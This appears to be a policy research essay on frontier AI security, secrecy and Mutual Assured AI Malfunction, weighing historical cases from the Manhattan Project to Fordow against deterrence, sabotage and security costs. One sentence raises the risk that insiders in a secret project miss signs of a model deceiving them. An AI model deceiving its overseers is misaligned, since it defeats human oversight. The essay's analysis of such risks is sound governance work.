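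The companies and the government kept an important AI capability from the public, for months according to VandeHei. If the report of the NSA's request is accurate, fear of theft also led the agency to ask for a smaller group of researchers under closer government supervision. But people who find a security flaw ordinarily warn those who can fix it before telling everyone else. The companies still employed the researchers and owned the models, and nothing in these accounts shows that either company was hiding superintelligence or that the government had classified their research.

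VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of the government's actions on encryption. If this claim is right, officials know about at least some unannounced internal models, which makes it harder for a company to deceive its government. But the public can't tell which models the government stopped, or whether the companies kept using them internally.

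Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Nothing announced about the task force suggests that it will build superintelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) attributes the name to Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Clayton leads the task force, and the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump didn't say what powers it would have or outline any oversight. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so his appointment brings AI policy closer to people who work in secret, but it is weak evidence of anything more.

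### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

People who call for a national AI project usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The army hid the cost, which eventually reached about $2 billion, in its general budget. Officials told seven congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, but most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

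Harry Truman almost found out about the Manhattan Project in 1943, when he was leading a Senate investigation into military spending. He asked about a huge plant in Washington State, which was being built to make plutonium. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, 13 days after becoming president and less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

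Stalin knew much earlier, because Soviet spies had penetrated the project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also took the secrecy itself as a clue. In 1942, he noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The American press also came close to exposing the project. In March 1944, a Cleveland newspaper described a mysterious scientific city in New Mexico, and a science fiction magazine printed a story about a uranium bomb that was accurate enough to prompt a visit from counterintelligence agents.

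Stronger security might have kept out the spies, but it would have done nothing to inform Congress.

Internal dissent had little effect. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing detailed surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held up the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent channel could prevent this, as long as the person in charge of the project doesn't control it.

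### The 1946 Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, also created a category called "restricted data". It covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. This information could be secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

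In 1979, the government used a later version of the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months, until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, doing so would remove the limit that now protects companies' own research. A researcher could then break the law by publishing a training method she had invented at home.

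The act also gave Congress an unusually strong right to information. The commission had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed", so legislators learned far more than they had during the war. But the committee became a keen promoter of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and other members of Congress had little independent information they could use to challenge it.

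Scientific advisers had the same difficulty. In October 1949, a committee led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members could speak frankly in secret, but they couldn't take their case to the public when Truman rejected their advice three months later.

Officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In a 1947 memo, the commission told staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Doctors working with the bomb program had injected 18 people with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. A state AI project would have similar reasons to classify a failed safety test, and it could do so under a rule written to stop theft.

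### Do secret programs take less care?

Secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium plant in Tennessee. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited in 1944 and found workers storing enriched uranium dissolved in water. The army had told them so little about the work that they didn't know water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of uranium to start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger, and the plant changed its procedures. The program corrected the problem itself, but only after someone with wider knowledge happened to see it.

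On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling had failed, causing the waste to heat up and dry out. Radioactive material fell on an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved roughly 1,000 people from the worst-hit villages within ten days, but took much longer to move some 10,000 others. Nobody is known to have died in the blast. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from dozens to thousands, but the higher figures are doubtful, partly because the plant had already dumped waste into a nearby river.

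A local newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of the accident years earlier but hadn't published them. The Soviet government didn't admit the accident until 1989, 32 years after it happened.

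Much of what went wrong with the tank happened because the Soviet Union had built Mayak in a rush to catch up with the American bomb. Secrecy did more than haste to worsen the consequences, since villagers who didn't know about the contamination couldn't avoid it or demand to be moved.

**The Sverdlovsk anthrax release.** In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million people, and killed at least 66. The site was part of a huge biological weapons program that violated a treaty the Soviet Union had ratified four years earlier. Ken Alibek, who later helped lead the program, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and a supervisor hadn't logged this, so the next shift started the equipment without a filter. Alibek wasn't there, so the details are uncertain.

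Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB seized hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and autopsy notes. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible in 1992, 13 years after the outbreak. Two years later, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day.

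Most victims fell ill a week or more after breathing in the spores. If the military had immediately told local doctors about the release, the doctors could have given antibiotics to people downwind before symptoms appeared. Instead, they had to identify the disease from victims' bodies, and then investigated the wrong source. The secrecy probably led to more deaths, even if an ordinary mistake caused the release.

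Both disasters happened in a dictatorship, so they can't separate the effects of secrecy and dictatorship by themselves. Three Western cases help.

| Event | Secret program | Time pressure | Dictatorship | When the public learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford iodine release, US, 1949 | Yes | Some | No | 1986 |
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Yes | Strong | Yes | 1976 from Medvedev, 1989 officially |
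| Windscale reactor fire, Britain, 1957 | Partly | Strong | No | Basic facts within days, full inquiry report in 1988 |
| Birmingham smallpox escape, Britain, 1978 | No | Some | No | Within weeks |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | 1992 officially |

The Windscale fire began less than two weeks after Kyshtym, at a plant whose operators had cut safety margins to make material for a hydrogen bomb. The British government quickly told the public about the fire and banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared that Congress would refuse to relax the 1946 act and resume sharing nuclear secrets.

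In 1949, American officials deliberately released radioactive iodine at Hanford, the plant Truman had asked about, to practice detecting Soviet plutonium production. They didn't warn the people living downwind, and the public found out 37 years later. The United States, a democracy, hid the release for longer than the Soviet Union hid the cause of either of its disasters.

The smallpox escape shows that openness doesn't prevent carelessness. The virus apparently got out of a university laboratory with poor safety practices and killed a medical photographer who worked upstairs. Once doctors identified the virus, health officials could trace and vaccinate hundreds of contacts, and only one other person caught the disease.

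In these cases, secrecy is a better explanation than haste or dictatorship for the failure to warn people. It is a weaker explanation for the accidents themselves, since similar mistakes happened in open institutions. Dictatorship surely made concealment easier, as the Soviet Union also hid many civilian disasters. Five selected cases can't show how much each cause contributed.

Secrecy could also cause an AI accident if the few insiders Kokotajlo worries about miss signs that a model is deceiving them. Segrè could recognize the danger at Oak Ridge because physicists already understood chain reactions. A secret AI project might have nobody who understood the problem, and outsiders who did might not know the project existed.

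## How protection against rivals can drive programs underground

Scientists and voters who can't examine a secret program can do little except complain about it, but a rival state can attack it or start a hidden program of its own. The rival's response depends partly on how much it can see.

Suppose China can read the internal messages of every leading American developer, and American agencies can do the same in China. Each government knows roughly how far ahead or behind it is. If one side starts an alarming project, the other finds out and can threaten to disrupt it, so neither gains much by trying. Tighter security removes this knowledge. A government that can't tell whether its rival is a month or two years from superintelligence may plan as if it were a month.

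Governments have overestimated rivals' secret weapons programs before. The United States began work on the atomic bomb largely because physicists feared that Germany was ahead. Allied investigators learned only in late 1944, from papers captured in Strasbourg, that the Germans had never come close to building one. In the late 1950s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, until satellite pictures helped show that it had only a handful. The US kept building missiles even after it learned this, so knowing that a rival is behind doesn't guarantee restraint.

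### Detection has to be faster than breakout

According to Barnett and Scher, mutual restraint can last only if countries can detect and respond to dangerous AI development in less than any one country's breakout time. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reasoned the same way. They lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, and gave inspectors regular access, so that other countries would have time to react.

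Suppose a country needs 12 months to get from fully automated AI research to a lead that nobody can reverse. Its rival has hacked the email of the country's AI developer, notices the change after three months, and needs four more to choose a response and carry it out, so it finishes in month seven. Now suppose the developer isolates its network, vets its staff and moves sensitive work into shielded rooms. The rival then takes ten months to notice and would finish its response in month 14, two months after the lead became irreversible.

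| Situation | Months to detect | Months to respond | Breakout time in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | 3 | 4 | 12 | 5 months to spare |
| Strong security | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2 months too late |
| Strong security, sabotage prepared in advance | 10 | 1 | 12 | 1 month to spare |
| Strong security, half the chips dismantled | 10 | 4 | 24 | 10 months to spare |
| Weak security, faster AI research | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 months too late |

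Strong security is dangerous in this example even if the developer never attempts a breakout. The rival has to commit to acting by month eight to stop a breakout in time, but its evidence won't arrive until month ten. It must therefore either act on suspicion or take the risk of waiting.

Preparing sabotage helps, but it means planting malicious code or aiming missiles in peacetime, which the other side may discover. Barnett and Scher also suggest lengthening breakout times by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. (The table assumes that halving the chips doubles the breakout time.) They warn that once AI can automate AI research, breakout may be quick even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete their best models, which would be hard to verify.

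Security also lengthens some breakout times. A hidden project that might be six months from a dangerous capability if it could steal a frontier model might be three years away if it couldn't, which would give even slow detection enough time. So when the leading developer tightens its security, other countries' secret projects become easier to catch in time, but any secret project of its own becomes harder to catch. At present this mainly hurts China, which is watching American companies that are ahead of its own.

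### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on states being able to sabotage each other's AI projects. They argue that a state that controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start by covertly spoiling training runs and go as far as destroying datacenters. If every state expects this, none should dare to race for superintelligence alone.

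Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation is already taking shape but has to be maintained. They want states to tell each other which steps would provoke which response, build datacenters far from cities, and be open about what those datacenters are doing. Otherwise a frightened government might bomb a site that only serves chatbot customers.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that introduced the strategy, Hendrycks writes that SL5 has benefits but is daunting to achieve and much less important than stopping terrorists and insiders, which he associates with SL3 or SL4. Powerful states can deter each other, but threats don't work reliably on a terrorist group with a stolen model. He also opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for AI because rivals would easily find its datacenters and sabotage them. Harris and Harris have a similar view of Chinese intentions but conclude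 nearly the opposite, that the US should build a site China can't penetrate.

### Can one security level stop theft and allow spying?

Barnett and Scher's requirement is narrower. Security should keep models from spreading to non-state groups but still let rival states spy on each other and carry out sabotage. They don't recommend a regime based on threats of sabotage, because they rate its risk of war as high. They ask whether developers' security will happen to fall within that range.

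On paper, SL3 leaves rival states largely able to follow a project, while SL4 should stop all but their few best attempts to get in. One successful attempt may be enough to steal a model, but following a project requires getting in repeatedly. Tightening security from SL3 to SL4 could therefore block much of what rivals can see while leaving some risk of theft. Limits on outgoing data have the opposite effect, because they hold back weights but not progress reports. The outcome depends on which measures a company adopts first.

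Even SL3 has two weaknesses for this purpose. If Chinese intelligence can get in, Russia probably can too, and so may North Korea, whose hackers steal for money. A state that steals a model may also fail to keep it safe. In 2017, North Korean hackers used a tool that had leaked from the NSA to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A model that China stole only to measure American progress could leak in the same way.

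The idea depends on a gap between the hacking abilities of states and criminals, and AI may also narrow that gap. If cheap AI agents give criminals the abilities of a state hacking group, no level of security will let states in while keeping criminals out.

To let a superpower observe its work without being able to steal it, a company would need a separate channel, such as agreed monitoring inside its datacenters. The company could keep that channel open while closing every other way in.

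Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue SL5, a conclusion most security experts would resist. Without SL5, rivals could see more and could use cyberattacks instead of missiles. He says those who prefer the race should harden datacenters and learn to train models across scattered sites.

A company, however, can hardly tell its customers that it has left itself open to foreign spies, and American policy research is moving toward stronger protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, calls for projects that would deter attacks on American AI assets. It recommends announcing red lines while keeping response options and intelligence sources secret. It also says such projects must manage the security dilemma, in which one state's defenses make others feel less safe.

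### Theft as a substitute for sabotage

Weak security can keep the peace even if nobody threatens sabotage. Delaney points out that if China can still steal American models late in an intelligence explosion, it may never fall far behind and so would have no need to attack. Delaney also notes that China might still lack the chips to keep up, even with the same models. A supporter of MAIM, replying to critics, counted theft of model weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states.

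*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it believed it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. SL5 security is meant to prevent theft and would also make disruption harder. A developer that shuts out every foreign intelligence service could therefore make the next few months more dangerous, especially if it does so suddenly and just before it automates its research. Theft is still undesirable, however, because stolen models also supply hidden projects that nobody can monitor.

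### Datacenters in bunkers and submarines

A state that expects sabotage can try to keep its AI cluster out of rivals' reach. One commenter on Hendrycks's post thought any government familiar with the strategy would put its cluster deep underground and disconnect it from outside networks. Its rivals would then struggle to tell whether the program was still catching up with ChatGPT or had already started using AI to do useful AI research.

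Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier datacenters are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat. Hardening one would take money and time that a racing state could spend on research. A state that did so anyway, after repeated warnings, would confirm its rivals' fears about its intentions.

Heat would probably make a datacenter inside a mountain hard to hide. The smaller hidden project in the AI Futures Project's scenario would need more than 500 megawatts, including cooling, and nearly all of that power would have to leave the mountain as heat. Power lines and cooling equipment would remain on the surface, where satellites could see them and missiles could hit them. For now, a bunker protects chips much better than it hides them. It mainly hides the work done inside, which a sealed building aboveground can also do.

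Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an international ban on datacenters in bunkers and on submarines. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a limit on what AI can do, because an inspector who finds a forbidden site doesn't need to know what its computers are running. Digging a new bunker also leaves tunnel entrances and heaps of rock that inspectors could look for. But large states already have underground command posts that they won't open to inspectors, and a government could put chips in one without any new digging.

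Submarines matter less at present. An American Ohio-class submarine has about 45 megawatts of propulsion power. If all of it ran chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the submarine could power about 50,000 H100e, a tenth of the smaller hidden project. A government would need ten nuclear submarines to match that project, and they would have little power left to move. But if the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls sharply, one submarine might be enough. A country would find it easier to accept a ban before it had built anything the ban would cover.

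Great powers have agreed to stay vulnerable before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Barnett and Scher cite, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. They also promised not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct the satellites and other national means each used to check on the other. The treaty lasted until the US withdrew in 2002. Companies that went without datacenter security would give up more effective protection than the two countries did, because that security does stop thieves, while the missile defenses of the time worked badly.

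### Whether rivals can see enough even now

Several critics doubt that states can watch each other well enough for MAIM to work, even with today's weak security. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), checks the strategy against conditions that theorists have set for successful deterrence, including a red line that others can monitor. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the line, but companies automate research gradually, so there may be no moment when a rival can tell that one has crossed it. A company can also get better at AI research without aiming to, since any strong new programming model helps.

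Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of sabotage to make states open their datacenters to inspection. But a state can't credibly threaten to stop its rival without knowing what the rival is doing, and it would learn that only from the inspections. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something other than dangerous AI projects, which looks more like blackmail.

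The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that the US might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or might count the chips correctly and miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the company operated openly. Arnold adds that the spying needed to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from the spying needed to copy it, so each side will try to block both. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions whether great powers would recognize the last threshold before superintelligence in time.

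In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, and a retaliatory strike will almost certainly do terrible damage, whereas AI progress is gradual and partly invisible, and a sabotaged project may recover. They write that, instead of accepting MAIM, the US could threaten massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its datacenters, and deliberately make its progress difficult to judge. This strategy would make the US project covert by design. Wildeford and Delaney call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

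Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from racing toward superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say most forecasts have an intelligence explosion taking months or years, long enough for others to notice. In their view, red lines can be vague and still work. The US has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that line. They add that MAIM depends on striking first rather than retaliating, so several comparisons with nuclear deterrence don't apply.

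The reply about vague red lines is fairly convincing, but it doesn't solve the problem of visibility. A government that is vague about how much it will tolerate still needs to know roughly how much is happening. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this when they count lax security at the labs among the reasons AI development is currently open to sabotage.

Delaney's estimates give a sense of how uncertain this is. He gives a 70% chance that China will come to believe it would be nearly powerless if only the US had superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the US will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen.

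If the critics are right, rivals already see too little of each other's AI programs for MAIM to work well, so tighter security would weaken deterrence less than MAIM's supporters fear. Neither the US nor China has visibly slowed its AI development for fear of sabotage. Tighter security today would mostly remove a means of deterrence that governments might want later.

### How much time an attack would buy

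Sabotage may also do too little to stop a program. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to a saved copy. In the exercises he has seen where people play out a race between the US and China, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

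A quantitative model of missile strikes on AI computing power gives similar results. Destroying even 90% of a country's chips has little lasting effect if the country keeps building, because each year adds more computing power than the year before. Bombing chip factories causes a longer delay, but mainly if it happens early, before anyone has much evidence of danger. Striking both chips and factories in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years, even when the attacker kept destroying most new chips as they came online. The attacker would have to hit dozens of sites in a country with nuclear weapons, and the defender could recover much of the lost time by seizing the surviving chips and giving them to its best developer.

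These results depend on uncertain forecasts of how AI will speed up its own research, and on the victim choosing to keep racing. A delay of one to three years could still be very valuable if it led to an agreement. But the survivors of such an attack would have strong reasons to disperse their chips, guard them with soldiers and keep their work secret.

### Iraq after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. International inspectors had access to it, and France had promised to shut it down if France detected an attempt to use the reactor for weapons, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but Iraq had no organization, staff or budget dedicated to building one.

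Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak*, based on new Iraqi sources, that within three months the attack on the reactor triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the nuclear program's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and its funding from $400 million to $10 billion. Former colleagues accused Hamza of exaggerating, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

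The new program enriched uranium, partly with a bulky electromagnetic method that the United States had dropped after the Second World War and that few people thought to look for. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb when the war began.

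Experts still disagree about whether the strike delayed Iraq overall. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Richard Betts of Columbia University, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), thought it may even have sped up the program. But Carpenter and Grufman, summarizing Braut-Hegghammer's article, note that secrecy slowed the Iraqis. An attack also doesn't always lead to a renewed effort. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have started again.

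### Fordow and the inspectors

Iran learned from the bombing of Osirak. In the 2000s it secretly built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, under perhaps 80 meters of rock. Western intelligence agencies found it during construction. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant in September 2009, days before American, British and French leaders revealed it.

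For the next 15 years or so, Fordow was heavily protected but no longer hidden. Inspectors visited regularly, and in early 2023 they reported particles of uranium enriched to nearly 84%, close to weapons grade. They could take samples despite the thick rock protecting the site because Iran let them in.

In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program, and American aircraft dropped 12 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within days, and the inspectors left in early July. By November 2025 they had returned to some undamaged sites but not to Fordow. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

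Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The bombing seriously damaged Iran's plants, but afterward outsiders knew less about what remained. If the comparison holds, states that carry out a MAIM attack should expect to lose much of their ability to observe the rival's program.

### The 2026 attacks on Amazon's datacenters

States have now attacked datacenters too. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. Debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and the attacks caused regional outages. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible military targets. It also threatened a $30 billion Stargate datacenter in the Emirates but did not strike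 it.

Delaney had written that missile strikes on civilian AI projects were far outside the norms of international affairs. Such strikes now seem less unthinkable. But Iran attacked commercial sites in small Gulf states, and nothing in the report suggests that it was trying to stop a dangerous AI project. Attacking one in the US or China would be much riskier. Owners may respond by adding air defenses, spreading their machines over more sites or saying less about where they are. The last two would make datacenters harder to monitor.

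### Being attacked and being secured

| Site | Protection before the attack | What outsiders could see before | What they could see afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | Light | A great deal, through inspectors and French staff | Very little of the new program until 1991 |
| Fordow | Very heavy | A great deal after 2009, through inspectors | Much less, with no inspectors inside as of November 2025 |
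| Amazon's Gulf datacenters | Ordinary commercial security | The sites, but not customers' work | No reported change |

Iraq hid its nuclear program because Israel had bombed a lightly protected, fairly open reactor. Iran hid Fordow because it feared the same treatment, and it blocked outside scrutiny again after being bombed. Measures against theft played little part in either country. These cases are therefore evidence about the effects of attacks and threats, but offer little evidence about the effects of locks, encryption or staff vetting.

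This is a problem for MAIM because the threat meant to restrain states also gives them their strongest reason to move projects underground. A company that encrypts its weights to prevent theft has no particular reason to conceal its datacenter or lie about its test results, but a government that expects a missile strike has reason to do both. If a state wants its rivals' projects to stay visible, frequent threats to destroy them may undermine that goal more than the rivals' own security measures do.

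Fordow also suggests that a heavily protected site can still be open to inspection as long as its owner consents. Iran allowed inspections for years while the plant sat under a mountain, then withdrew its consent after the bombing. An AI developer could in principle have SL5 security and still admit inspectors, but their access would depend on its government's goodwill just when rivals were most alarmed.

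### The Open Skies Treaty

Barnett and Scher point to the Treaty on Open Skies as a case in which rivals agreed to be watched. President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the treaty in 1992. It took effect ten years later and eventually had more than 30 members.

Each member of the Treaty on Open Skies had to accept a quota of unarmed flights over its whole territory, at short notice. The host country could inspect the aircraft and put its own people on board. The rules limited ordinary photographs to a resolution of 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could buy copies. These limits made the flights tolerable because a country knew what its visitors could photograph, and could let them count its tanks without leaving its military networks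 open to hackers.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 observation flights over each other's territory. But the US accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left the treaty in November 2020. Russia left a year later. The arrangement lasted almost two decades but failed as relations got worse, when countries most needed the reassurance.

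For AI, similar flights would add little to the satellite images anyone can already buy, because aerial cameras can't show what the chips inside a datacenter are doing either.

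## Whether security costs move the work to less careful developers

Tighter security also takes money and time. If that burden is large and falls on only some developers, the others gain an advantage, and part of the work may move to them. They could be foreign companies, domestic competitors with weaker defenses, or a secret project. A rule meant to prevent theft could then shift more of the research to developers who take fewer precautions.

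Four things have to be true for security costs to move the work to less careful developers. Security has to cost enough to change who is ahead or where companies build. The rules have to be stricter for some developers than for others. Staff and chips have to be able to move, unless the other developers already have their own. The developers who take over the work also have to be less careful than those who gave it up, because otherwise the shift adds little danger.

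Uneven rules are the easiest of these to confirm. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. Companies also bear only a fraction of the harm a theft would cause, so they have little reason to accept that disadvantage. A company that adopts the SL5 draft still decides for itself which models are capable enough to need protection, so it could avoid some of the cost by moving work to models it has exempted.

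### What SL5 would cost

Public estimates of the cost of security are rough. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities, which the US government would own, to need tens of billions of dollars. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI datacenter at nearly $40 billion, so much of Nevo's figure would presumably pay for an ordinary datacenter rather than for its security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure. A company spending that much could probably afford a few billion dollars more per site, though a smaller developer might not.

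The time that security takes may be a bigger obstacle. Nevo thinks the US would need years to protect its AI systems against the most capable states, even if national security already depended on doing so. IAPS says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to achieve it. A company that waits until its models are dangerous will therefore pay more and may have to stop work while it rebuilds.

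Lost productivity could be the largest burden of tighter security. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers can't write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights. They have to test each program and get it cryptographically signed first. All data from outside waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, and people review anything suspicious. Outgoing transfers that exceed the data cap have to travel on encrypted drives. That may rule out training one model across several sites, or limit the sites to exchanging updates roughly once a day.

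The draft softens this by allowing looser rules outside the weight enclaves, where AI systems can run experiments in confined environments. Safety research might still suffer more than other work, because much of it involves testing the newest model in unusual ways, and each unusual experiment would need approval.

Nobody knows how much tighter security would slow a developer down. Aschenbrenner used 10% as an example. If security slows the leading developer by a fixed percentage while its rival continues at the speed both had before, the time until the rival catches up is the lead divided by the slowdown.

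| Slowdown from security | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 25% | 8 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a careful American developer would lose its lead over a domestic competitor long before it lost its lead over China. The work would therefore shift first to another American company, and the US government could prevent that by applying the same rules to both companies.

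The table also assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. Security also directly prevents some theft. If it slows the developer by 10% but removes stolen methods that supplied 20% of a rival's progress, the developer's lead grows. Security therefore helps against a rival that relies on theft, but not against a domestic competitor that does its own research.

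### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 is the best public example of a developer trading speed for security, though security was only part of the reason. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

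Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing described a delay of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes. This may be the same delay. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's capability gains relative to its competitors'.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

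Starting one training run six weeks late delays dangerous AI by only 2 to 3 days because when AI becomes dangerous depends on all the research that leads up to it, and Anthropic didn't stop that research. Its staff can still test new methods in smaller runs, improve existing models through later stages of training, and use those models in their work. When the large run starts in January, it can include whatever they have learned since November, so the finished model may be better than the one they would otherwise have trained.

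Other ways of slowing down have larger modeled effects because they restrict the research itself or apply again and again.

| Measure | What it delays | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before each new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days in the same way | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
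| Capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

The last estimate comes from Dean and Larsen, and the others from Lifland. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

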